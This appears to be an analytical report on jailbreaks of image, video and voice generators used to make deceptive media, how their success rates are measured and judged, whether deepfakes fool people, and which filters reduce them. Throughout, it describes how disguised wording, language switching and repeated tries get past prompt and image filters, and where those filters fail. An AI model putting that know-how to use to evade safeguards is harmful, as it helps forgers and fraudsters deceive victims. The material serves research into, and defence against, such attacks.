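A live consent check is easy for honest users cloning their own voice, who only have to read a sentence or two aloud. It is a bigger obstacle for a filmmaker who wants to recreate the voice of an actor who has died, or for a family with old recordings of a relative who can no longer speak. A company could review such requests by hand, as Consumer Reports suggests when it recommends supervised cloning instead of do-it-yourself tools.

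## What do published success rates measure?

*PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to make politically sensitive pictures of real public figures for 86% of requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's election tests had a failure rate of 41%. In the chart study by Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues, AI readers gave the attacker's intended wrong answer to about 11% of the questions they had originally got right. Each percentage counts a different event, so these figures don't show that the jailbreak works twice as well as the Center's prompts or eight times as well as the charts.

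### From a request to a false belief

An attempt to deceive someone with generated output has to get through four steps, and some attempts fail at each one. The product must accept the request, and the output must match what the user wanted, look authentic, and lead someone to draw the false conclusion.

In an invented example, researchers send an image generator 200 requests for forged receipts. For each step, the table shows how many attempts are left and a real study that measures success only up to that point.

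| Step | Attempts left | Success rate | Real study that stops here |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The product accepts the request | 120 | 60% | Xie and colleagues' pilot comparison of text and image requests |
| The output matches the intent | 90 | 45% | Choi and colleagues' test of political images |
| The output looks authentic | 60 | 30% | The Center for Countering Digital Hate's election tests |
| A reader draws the false conclusion | 24 | 12% | Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues' test of misleading charts |

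The same attack could therefore have a published success rate of 60%, 45%, 30% or 12%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Researchers who showed readers only the 60 authentic-looking receipts would report 40% (24 ÷ 60), because they would leave out every failed request. The 11% for charts is also a share of readers' answers, not of requests to the models that designed the charts.

Choi and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if ChatGPT produced an image, the image kept the politically sensitive meaning, and the public figure was recognisable. Five people judged the images against shared guidelines, but nobody tested whether viewers believed them. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate also judged whether images were likely to mislead, but they did not test this on viewers.

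Some studies report results for several steps separately, which shows where attempts fail. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of unsafe images, reports how often prompts pass the filter, how well the pictures match the original request, and how often the whole attack succeeds.

### How much the jailbreak adds

A jailbreak's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often direct requests succeed. ChatGPT blocked all 240 of Choi and colleagues' direct requests, so the jailbreak accounts for the entire 86% success rate. Ying and colleagues tested a jailbreak that puts harmful text into pictures. It succeeded in 66% of attempts on average, but direct requests succeeded in about 26%, so the jailbreak added about 40 percentage points.

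The number of tries can matter as much as the wording. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. Real tries often aren't independent, since many attacks adjust each try based on earlier failures, but the success rate still rises with the number of tries. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), an automated attack on an image generator succeeded for 63% of prompts with up to 5 tries, 78% with up to 10 and 99% with up to 50.

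Repeating a direct request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In an earlier comparison of text jailbreaks, direct requests to the model Llama 2 7B succeeded 31% of the time, while the best jailbreak scored 88%. For *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 prompts from that comparison directly to the same model, 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. 83% of the prompts worked at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't exact, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model.

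Unequal numbers of tries have also distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported its method beat a rival by 89% to 31%. The winning method used the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the rival had only one. Nguyen and colleagues saw a ranking reverse when they limited each method to five responses. A method that rewrites prompts had beaten one based on fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%, but lost by 16% to 66% under the limit. The change also gave the rewriting method fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

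A success rate that allows many tries is often realistic for deceptive output, because a forger needs only one good receipt and can discard the rest. A single-try rate is more informative when someone wants thousands of fakes, or when the company would close their account after a few suspicious requests. A graph of success against the number of tries would cover both cases.

### The choice of prompts and products

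A test can also exaggerate a danger by including requests that aren't harmful. One prompt in the set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities asked for something that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

*Beyond Visual Safety* (2026) criticises earlier image studies for including subjects that models draw on a plain request, which makes jailbreaks look more effective than they are. It excludes those subjects from its own prompts. This makes sense for measuring jailbreaks but would be a mistake in a study of deception, because a test without receipts would miss the biggest problem if a generator makes forged receipts for anyone who asks.

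A success rate averaged over many kinds of harm may be a poor measure of how well a jailbreak produces deceptive content. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study of video generators, used 50 prompts from each of 14 categories. Only one category is misinformation, although the ones on public figures and politics could also involve deceptive videos. A jailbreak could therefore have a high overall success rate while failing at most requests for false news.

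Results can also depend on whether researchers use a company's app or its programming interface (API). Ying and colleagues used APIs. Choi and colleagues used ChatGPT's website, where a chat model handles the request before the image generator receives it. The image generator was always gpt-image-1, but the success rate was 86% with GPT-4o as the chat model, 68% with GPT-5 and 76% with GPT-5.1, even though the researchers adjusted the attack for each chat model. Testing an image generator through its API therefore can't establish how safe the app is.

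### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

By 2024, many papers on text jailbreaks were reporting success rates close to 100%. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that researchers often exaggerated these rates substantially, partly because each team designed its own test. An "empty jailbreak" gets past a model's refusal but produces nothing useful to the attacker.

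Their remedy was StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden prompts with an automated judge that scores the quality of the answer as well as checking for a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues give the scoring formula as

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is completely vague and unconvincing.

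Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how responses are scored. One attack they tested translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when a check only looked for typical refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model scored the responses using StrongREJECT's instructions. They read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

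A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbreaking them. The models answered, but their accuracy in maths fell by up to 92%.

This loss of performance has shrunk as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 33.1% on average, but those of the more capable Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. The tests were multiple-choice science questions, so the figures don't carry over directly to pictures or sound. Choi and colleagues saw a similar loss in pictures, where heavily disguised prompts often produced irrelevant images. Lightly disguised prompts kept the meaning but were refused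 more often. Counting only accepted requests would therefore make heavy disguise look more successful, even when the pictures were useless.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Most studies have too many outputs for people to check, so they use another AI model as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of its errors as

reported rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose h is 90% and f is 20%. A true rate of 60% then appears as 62%, which is close, but a true rate of zero appears as 20%. The error is largest when attacks rarely succeed, so a judge like this would make a perfect defence look leaky.

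Judges may also make more errors on one product's output than on another's. Even when a judge is equally accurate on two systems, it can make different kinds of errors on each, which distorts the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest set of human checks, covering 6,642 text responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges did little better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, and sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

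The title overstates the problem somewhat. The researchers had people check only flagged responses, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges easily get right, so the results show only that judges are poor at sorting difficult cases. But repeated tries produce many difficult cases. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would report about ten successes even if all 10,000 tries failed.

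Model judges of images also tend to overcount successes, though by less. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026), four model judges and three people assessed the same 350 edited pictures. On one measure of success, the models' rates ranged from 79% to 93%, compared with 78% for the people. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026), people also gave high harm scores less often than models did. The smallest model judge in that study seemed to overlook subtle edits, which is a serious weakness when the pictures being judged are doctored photographs.

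Model judges can also undercount harmful responses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a model judge disagreed with people on 14 of 200 text responses, and in 13 of those it had missed real harm. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard correction from every published rate.

Model judges seem most reliable on concrete questions. *VTR-Bench* (2026), which tests how well video generators render writing, used a model judge to answer yes-or-no questions about whether each video contained the requested scene and motion. The judge matched the majority of people on 92% of the questions. Ying and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, agreed with people 92.5% of the time about harmful text in pictures. The main judge in *AVENUE* (2026) agreed with people only 67.0% of the time about the quality of edited video with sound, but people agreed with each other just 71.1% of the time.

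Matters of degree can be even harder to judge. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three model judges compared pairs of images by how strongly they expressed certain values. Most people rated the images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while most of the models did so in only 5. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so agreement between several model judges is weak evidence that they are right.

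None of these studies tested whether a judge can predict deception. Their results suggest that a model could check whether a fake memo has the right seal and wording, but that researchers should ask people whether it looks authentic.

Chen and colleagues sampled ten frames from each five-second video, one every half second, and counted the video as a success if GPT-4o flagged any frame as unsafe. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless frames, and its errors were independent, about 18% of harmless videos would count as successes (1 − 0.98^10). Errors on similar frames probably aren't independent, so the real share would be smaller.

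### What a good study would report

A good study of deceptive output would report how many attempts got through each of the four steps, starting from the same set of requests. Researchers would send direct requests as many times as they tried the jailbreak, and include legitimate requests to measure how much the safeguards hinder honest users. People would check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product and attack, including outputs the judge counted as failures.

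For the last step, the researchers would show the outputs to people who hadn't made them and compare their answers with those of a control group that saw genuine or correct versions. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues did this for charts but didn't measure the deception rate. Such an experiment costs more than an automated judge, but a random sample of the authentic-looking outputs would be enough to estimate how many deceive people.

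Even a careful study may be impossible to repeat, because companies change their products without notice. Choi and colleagues tested the models available on November 12, 2025, and confirmed on November 25 that the attack still worked. They also reported the weakness to OpenAI and Google, which gave the companies a chance to fix it. If the same prompts fail today, the original result may still have been correct.

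*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly for this reason, and partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judging. It used open-weight models instead, which anyone can keep and test again. But these models lack a commercial product's filters, so the results that are easiest to repeat are the least informative about the products most people use.

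Researchers who test commercial products can at least record the date, the product version and whether they used the app or the API, and save every output. Other people can then check how the outputs were judged, even after the product has changed. Publishing hundreds of convincing fakes of real people would itself be harmful, so researchers may have to share them only with people who agree not to release them.

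## Do these fakes deceive people outside the laboratory?

Generated fakes deceive people in everyday life. Researchers have often measured whether people fail to spot a fake, and sometimes whether they believe the claim it supports, but they know very little about whether people act on that belief.

A fake can have one of these effects without the others. Someone who mistakes a generated picture of a flood for a photograph forms no false belief about the flood if it really happened. Someone else may know that a video of a politician is fake and still trust the politician less after watching it.

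### Can people tell generated media from real media?

Several recent studies have tested how well people detect AI-generated images. The largest, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues), analysed about 287,000 answers from an online quiz. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used a selection of 120 difficult images. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used portraits, some made with image generators available in July 2025.

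In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed students muted five-second video clips, mostly of one person speaking. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) used videos of historical, film and nature scenes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and played short clips to people who didn't know the speakers.

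| Study | Participants | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits | 85% |
| Roca and colleagues | Over 12,500 | Images | 62% |
| Pavão | 165 | Difficult images | 54% |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | Muted videos of a speaker | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Videos of varied scenes | 60% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voice clips | 64% |

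The figures for Shykula et al. and Barrington et al. are averages of each study's separate results for real and generated items. Random guessing would score 50%, so most people did only a little better than chance.

Kim and Kim's result is much higher, partly because two thirds of their images were AI-generated, so a participant who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age among people using phones.

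The subtitle of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results. The students called 52.6% of the generated videos fake, which Shykula and colleagues describe as "near chance", but they called only 24% of the real videos fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two percentages would have been about the same.

The subtitle does fit one of the seven generators, LTX 2.3. When it started from a frame of a real video, students identified only 25.2% of its clips as AI-generated, about the rate expected if the clips had looked completely real. They identified 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0. LTX 2.3 is an open model, so making videos like these doesn't require a jailbreak.

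A scam victim usually has to judge whether the caller is who they claim to be. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 304 listeners, who didn't know that any of the voices were generated. The listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely mistook two similar-sounding real people for the same person. A relative of the cloned person knows the real voice better than these listeners did, but may be frightened and hear the clone over a poor phone line.

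*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested 22 people on voices in scam scenarios and found an accuracy of only 37.5%. The small sample makes this weak evidence that people do worse than guessing, and participants showed almost no tendency either to tell the voices apart or to consistently mistake one kind for the other.

These tests probably overstate how often people notice fakes in daily life, because they ask participants to look for them. But they also remove useful clues, such as who posted a video and whether its claim is plausible. In a 2020 experiment, 89% of people recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, while only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an ordinary remark about tax, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Fakes that make ordinary claims are probably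 more convincing than those that make sensational ones.

### Do fakes change beliefs more than false text does?

In the same research, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger compared formats directly by showing 5,724 Americans a news feed. Some of the feeds contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a presidential candidate. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text.

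The video had no measurable advantage, although all three formats deceived many people. The experiment is six years old, and today's videos look better and cost much less to make.

Newer experiments mostly support the idea that video isn't uniquely persuasive. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with easily available tools, then tested them on 443 people. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that the deepfakes made viewers less willing to vote for the targeted politicians, but did not consistently work better than the same claims in text.

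Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims about two subjects. For the disappearance of flight MH370, participants found text, AI-generated material and video equally credible. For Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they found video the most credible, which was real footage taken out of context.

These experiments can't settle the question for all generated media. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Many had poor methods and didn't compare deepfakes with other false content, so they couldn't show whether the deepfake itself made a difference.

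The quality of a picture may still matter. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, paired generated images with false headlines and asked 212 people to rate both. People believed a headline more when they thought its picture was realistic and gave strong evidence for the claim. But someone inclined to believe a headline may also find its picture more convincing. The experiment also didn't test headlines without pictures, so it doesn't show how much the pictures added to belief.

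A deepfake can still influence people who have been warned that it's fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, people rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among people given no warning, 0.62 among those warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group that couldn't hear the incriminating words.

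The warning therefore removed about 60% of the video's effect:

(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

Even people who believed the warning tended to rely on the video. But the man and his story were invented, and participants had little else to go on. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting could explain some of the effect. In real life, people may know more about the accused, and a wrong judgement has consequences.

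A fake can also do harm without seeming believable. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, viewers rated a deepfake of a politician low in credibility, but it still created a false belief and worsened their opinion of the politician. Asking people whether a video looks credible may therefore underestimate its harm.

### Who has used generated fakes, and how did they make them?

The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 is estimated to have reached tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire, but nobody knows how many stayed at home because of it. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician, Paul Carpenter, received $150 for making the audio with ElevenLabs, whose voice cloning cost as little as $5 a month. The authorities fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million and the telecoms company that carried it $1 million.

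Carpenter probably didn't need a jailbreak, since ElevenLabs still relied on users' promises when Consumer Reports published its tests a year later.

OpenAI's threat reports describe several influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning Russian operatives who had used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operatives mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It is unclear whether they had to get around a refusal to make the documents.

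Operatives sometimes divide the work between products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian group that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models. As with the Brennan Center's request for a hundred image prompts, each company may see only part of the process. It is unknown whether the group needed a jailbreak at either stage.

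Some operations use generated images to support a claim that people can reasonably debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that made comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The operators hid their identities, which is deceptive even if the claim is partly true. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome of that debate. It is unclear whether the images required a jailbreak.

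Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP identified AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly deserting, one of which had a Sora logo. GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network, published their article. The makers may have used direct requests rather than jailbreaks, since direct requests often worked in NewsGuard's test of Sora 2.

One of the few studies of how people react to fakes outside the laboratory concerns Sudan. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a generated recording in which the army chief, General al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the replies and found that only 10.3% raised the possibility of AI. Most people who replied distrusted the recording, but mainly because the post conflicted with their politics. Others believed the recording but rejected the presenter's interpretation of it. People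 who reply to a post aren't typical of everyone who sees it, so the study can't show how many people the recording deceived. The tool used to generate the recording is unknown.

Deception is harder to measure across whole elections. The IPIE (2025), an international panel of scientists who study the information environment, built a database of incidents from 2024 and found that generative AI was widely used for campaigning. That includes open and harmless uses, so the finding doesn't measure deception. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the 2026 US midterms. The Brennan Center's tests that year show which fakes the tools would make, but not which ones voters saw.

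Forged receipts and identity papers attract less public attention than political fakes. A shop may never learn that it refunded a customer because of a forged photograph, and a bank that detects a forgery has little reason to announce it. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, said in 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, up from none a year earlier. AppZen benefits if companies worry about such receipts, and its figure leaves out any that its software missed. Little is known about how people made the receipts or whether they needed a jailbreak.

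Some forgers use services built for forgery. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, which sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15. One of these pictures passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Whether or not OnlyFake used neural networks, as it claimed, its customers had no safeguard to overcome.

Fraud using faked voices and faces can be very profitable. In early 2024, criminals stole about $25 million from the engineering company Arup by deceiving an employee in Hong Kong with deepfakes of senior colleagues on a video call. The tools they used are not publicly known, so the case can't show whether better safeguards would have helped.

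### The case that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI will do little to make misinformation worse. The internet already contains far more false content than anyone could read, and most people see little of it. Demand limits its spread, so producing more won't necessarily increase the number of people who believe it. More realistic fakes may not make much difference either, since forgers could already edit photographs, and many successful falsehoods have no convincing evidence behind them.

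In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found that about half of the deepfakes had no deceptive purpose. They concluded that people could have cheaply made content similar to the deceptive ones without AI. They argue that reducing the demand for political misinformation matters more than restricting the tools used to make it.

Evidence from wars supports the point about simple fakes. In *The visual nature of information warfare*, Hameleers examined false visual stories about armed conflicts from fact-checkers' databases. Most used existing footage with a false date or place, or presented fiction as fact. Anyone can mislabel footage by writing a new caption, and a clip of a real explosion has none of the visual errors that can reveal a generated one.

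Influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said they still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024). But OpenAI's threat reports cover only the operations it caught, and careless ones are easier to catch. A low number of likes or shares also doesn't show how many people believed a fake.

People may be getting harder to fool with deepfakes. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026), by Valenzuela and Herasimenka of the IPIE, describes the IPIE's analysis of 24 trials with more than 33,000 participants. Deepfakes were less credible to participants in newer studies than in older ones, while generated text became more credible. Valenzuela and Herasimenka conclude that text is the more immediate threat. They also warn that most of the trials took place under controlled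 conditions in the United States and Western Europe, and that research takes years while generators improve within months.

### Why generated fakes may still matter

The argument about demand works best for political misinformation, which people often seek out and share because it suits their views. It works much less well for fraud, because a person who gets a call from an imitation of their grandchild, or an insurer who receives a forged photograph of a damaged car, wants the truth and has no wish to believe the fake.

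Fraud can also pay when almost everyone sees through it. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in v on average, the criminal makes a profit when

p × v > c

If a call with a cloned voice costs $1 and a successful one brings in $5,000, the criminal profits when more than one call in 5,000 works. A political fake that persuaded one viewer in 5,000 would rarely change an election. Lower costs therefore matter more for fraud than for political persuasion, because they make previously unprofitable attempts profitable.

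Sceptics can point out that scammers impersonated relatives long before they could clone voices. Measuring the effect of cloning therefore requires comparing the success rates of the same scam with and without a cloned voice. Laboratory results suggest that cloning helps scammers, but they don't show how much more money criminals make by using it.

Cost and volume matter in politics too, especially when news breaks quickly. The false video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv was one of hundreds of generated videos on X after the first Israeli and US strikes on Iran in March 2026. Tens of thousands of people watched it, and Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared it. Real footage from another war might have worked just as well, but somebody would have had to find a suitable clip, and fact-checkers can sometimes trace old footage to its source, while a generated video has no earlier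 original.

Generated media also make it easier for dishonest people to dismiss real evidence, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on video can say the video is a deepfake. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, which found that the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real media were fake.

Political loyalty makes such denials more effective. In research by Barari, Lucas and Munger, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted as authentic a real clip of Barack Obama apparently hinting at a deal with Russia's president after an election. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The experiment can't show how much of this distrust came from deepfakes, because people dismissed unwelcome news before deepfakes existed.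 But growing scepticism about pictures has a drawback if people apply it to real ones.

The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different harms. The sceptics have good evidence that generated fakes have not transformed elections, and that older, cheaper methods could replace most of them. That evidence has little bearing on theft from individuals and companies, where a single successful fake can cost the victim a lot of money.

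### The missing evidence on charts

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a misleading chart designed by an AI model deceived people outside an experiment. The closest evidence is the human study in *ChartAttack*, whose participants had no stake in the result.

The closest documented case involves slanted data rather than a misleading chart. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake think tank that published a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote the index, and the campaign seems to have reached relatively few people. Promoting an index requires no jailbreak unless OpenAI's safeguards can detect who is behind it.

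The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that deceptive charts made by models are rare. A chart with a truncated axis looks the same whether a model or a person designed it, and fact-checkers have little reason to find out which. The designer can also blame poor taste or a software default, an excuse that someone caught with a forged memo doesn't have.

Studies of ordinary charts from the COVID-19 pandemic provide some of the missing evidence. In *Viral Visualizations* (2021), Crystal Lee and colleagues found that opponents of mask rules shared charts that often followed standard design practice and used official data. This finding, like Lisnic and colleagues' analysis of Twitter posts, suggests that the arguments people make with charts are a bigger problem than the charts' design. It also shows that charts can spread misleading claims during a real emergency.

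Such studies can't show how many readers changed their minds or behaviour because of a chart, since people who shared one often agreed with it already. They also can't show what AI adds. A model could easily produce a different chart for every audience, but most would go unread if there is little demand for them. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to identify which charts in circulation came from a model and compare their spread and effects with those of charts made by people.

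## Which safeguards reduce deceptive output, and at what cost?

Filters can stop most known attacks on image and video generators if developers specify what the filters should detect. In two studies, defences cut the success rates of attacks that produce political pictures and misinformation videos from 50–94% to 8–28%. Stricter filters also refuse more legitimate requests, and companies rarely publish how many. Labels and watermarks barely inconvenience honest users, but they help only if they remain intact when files are shared and somebody checks for them.

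### Checking the request and the picture

In political image tests by Choi and colleagues, ChatGPT blocked every direct request, but up to 86% of requests succeeded when the researchers used wording and language to hide the political subject from the prompt filter. They then built a two-layer defence.

The first layer translates the whole prompt into one language, chosen to suit the countries involved, before the usual filter checks it. This cut the jailbreak success rate to 14–18%, depending on the chat model. Some prompts still got through because translation didn't turn indirect descriptions back into plain names.

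The second layer checks the finished picture. Choi and colleagues tested several open-source filters on 207 pictures that the jailbreak had produced and 207 harmless pictures of politicians. For filters with an adjustable threshold, the table gives results at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Filter | Jailbreak pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falconsai | 0% | 1% |
| Marqo-NSFW | 7.3% | 1% |
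| Stable Diffusion's filter | 15.5% | 1% |
| LlavaGuard, standard rules | 15.9% | 0% |
| LlavaGuard, with added political rules | 47.8% | 0.5% |

The first three look for sexual or other explicit content, so their poor results are unsurprising. LlavaGuard is a multimodal model that follows a written policy. Under its standard rules, it described a politician giving a Nazi salute as "a person in a suit waving a hand" and rated the picture safe. After the researchers added a rule about politicians in sensitive contexts, which required no retraining, LlavaGuard caught three times as many pictures.

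It still missed 108 of the 207. It often failed to recognise heads of state, and it tended to treat writing in other languages as safe. It also couldn't tell whether a politician pictured with a slogan held that view.

With both layers in place, 28 of the 240 disguised prompts (11.7%) still succeeded. Translation prevented 163 of the original 207 successes, and the image check blocked 16 of the pictures produced by the other 44.

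The 11.7% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers had written the prompts to beat ChatGPT's existing filters, and an attacker who knew about the new defence could adapt to it.

The effect on honest users is also uncertain. The image check flagged only one of the 207 harmless pictures, but these showed politicians in ordinary situations, such as standing in front of a crowd. Satirical pictures would be a much harder test. Choi and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the translation step, which would also affect people who mix languages for innocent reasons.

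Some products need a basic prompt filter before a defence like this. Google's Nano Banana Pro generated images for 77% of the undisguised requests, and the jailbreak raised that only to 85%.

### Predicting how a video will develop

TrajShield, a defence by Zou and colleagues, uses a language model to predict the scene before any video is generated. The model separates the fixed parts of the prompt (the people, the place and the style) from the action, and describes the action at the beginning, middle and end.

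For each of these three moments, k, the model gives three scores from 0 to 1. The score c_k measures how harmful the moment is in itself, t_k how far the change from the previous moment escalates towards harm, and p_k how likely the scene is to end in harm if it continues. The overall risk is the highest of the three:

r_k = max(c_k, t_k, p_k)

If the risk never exceeds a set limit, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, the model rewrites the action only from the first moment that exceeds the limit. For example, if two men argue in a car park and then fight, the model might keep the argument but replace the fight with a tense standoff.

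Zou and colleagues tested this on six video generators with 50 direct requests in each of 14 categories. The average success rate fell from 70.2% to 17.8%. The table shows the rates for the two categories most relevant to deception.

| Generator | Misinformation: undefended | Misinformation: defended | Public figures: undefended | Public figures: defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 80% | 14% | 48% | 12% |
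| Hailuo 2.3 | 86% | 12% | 22% | 16% |
| Kling 2.1 | 50% | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 76% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Veo 3.1 | 78% | 8% | 84% | 10% |
| Sora 2 | 94% | 28% | 92% | 22% |

Each figure is based on only 50 prompts, so a difference of a few points means little, but the drop in misinformation is large for every generator. Simpler defences did much worse than TrajShield. Across all categories on Sora 2, the success rate was 82.4% with a list of banned words, 68.3% with a classifier for toxic text, 51.6% when a language model was asked to clean up the prompt, and 20.9% with TrajShield. Against four jailbreak methods, TrajShield held average success rates to roughly 6% to 21%.

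It's less clear how well this would work against a careful forger. A language model can predict that an argument may become a fight, but it has far fewer cues in a fake like the one of an election official removing ballots, where no single moment looks harmful.

To test whether the safeguard made ordinary videos worse, Zou and colleagues ran 300 prompts about everyday activities. A score for how well the video matched the prompt barely changed on Sora 2 (0.715 before, 0.716 after) and fell slightly on Veo 3.1 (0.717 to 0.701). These prompts were easy cases, like the harmless pictures in Choi and colleagues' test.

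Unlike refusing a request, rewriting it can also make the output less accurate. For example, someone making a documentary might ask for a re-enactment of a real riot and get a video of a peaceful crowd, without being told that the product changed the request.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how its safeguards work together. For the ChatGPT Images 2.0 system card, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of these, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%.

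If the two checks missed images independently of each other, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.772)(1 − 0.873) ≈ 0.971

or 97.1%. The measured rate is only one point lower, so the checks seem to make mostly different mistakes. That's a good reason to run both.

In the product's slower "thinking mode", 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode, because the model often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture. But the filters caught a smaller share of the rule-breaking images in thinking mode (87.5%) than in standard mode, so slightly under 1% of all images in each mode both broke the rules and escaped the filters.

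OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives separate results for political prompts. Forbidden images would have reached the user for 0.35% of these prompts with one of the two new models and 0.71% with the other, compared with 1.06% with Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and three images out of about 283, so they aren't evidence of an improvement. OpenAI says none of the differences in this measure was statistically significant.

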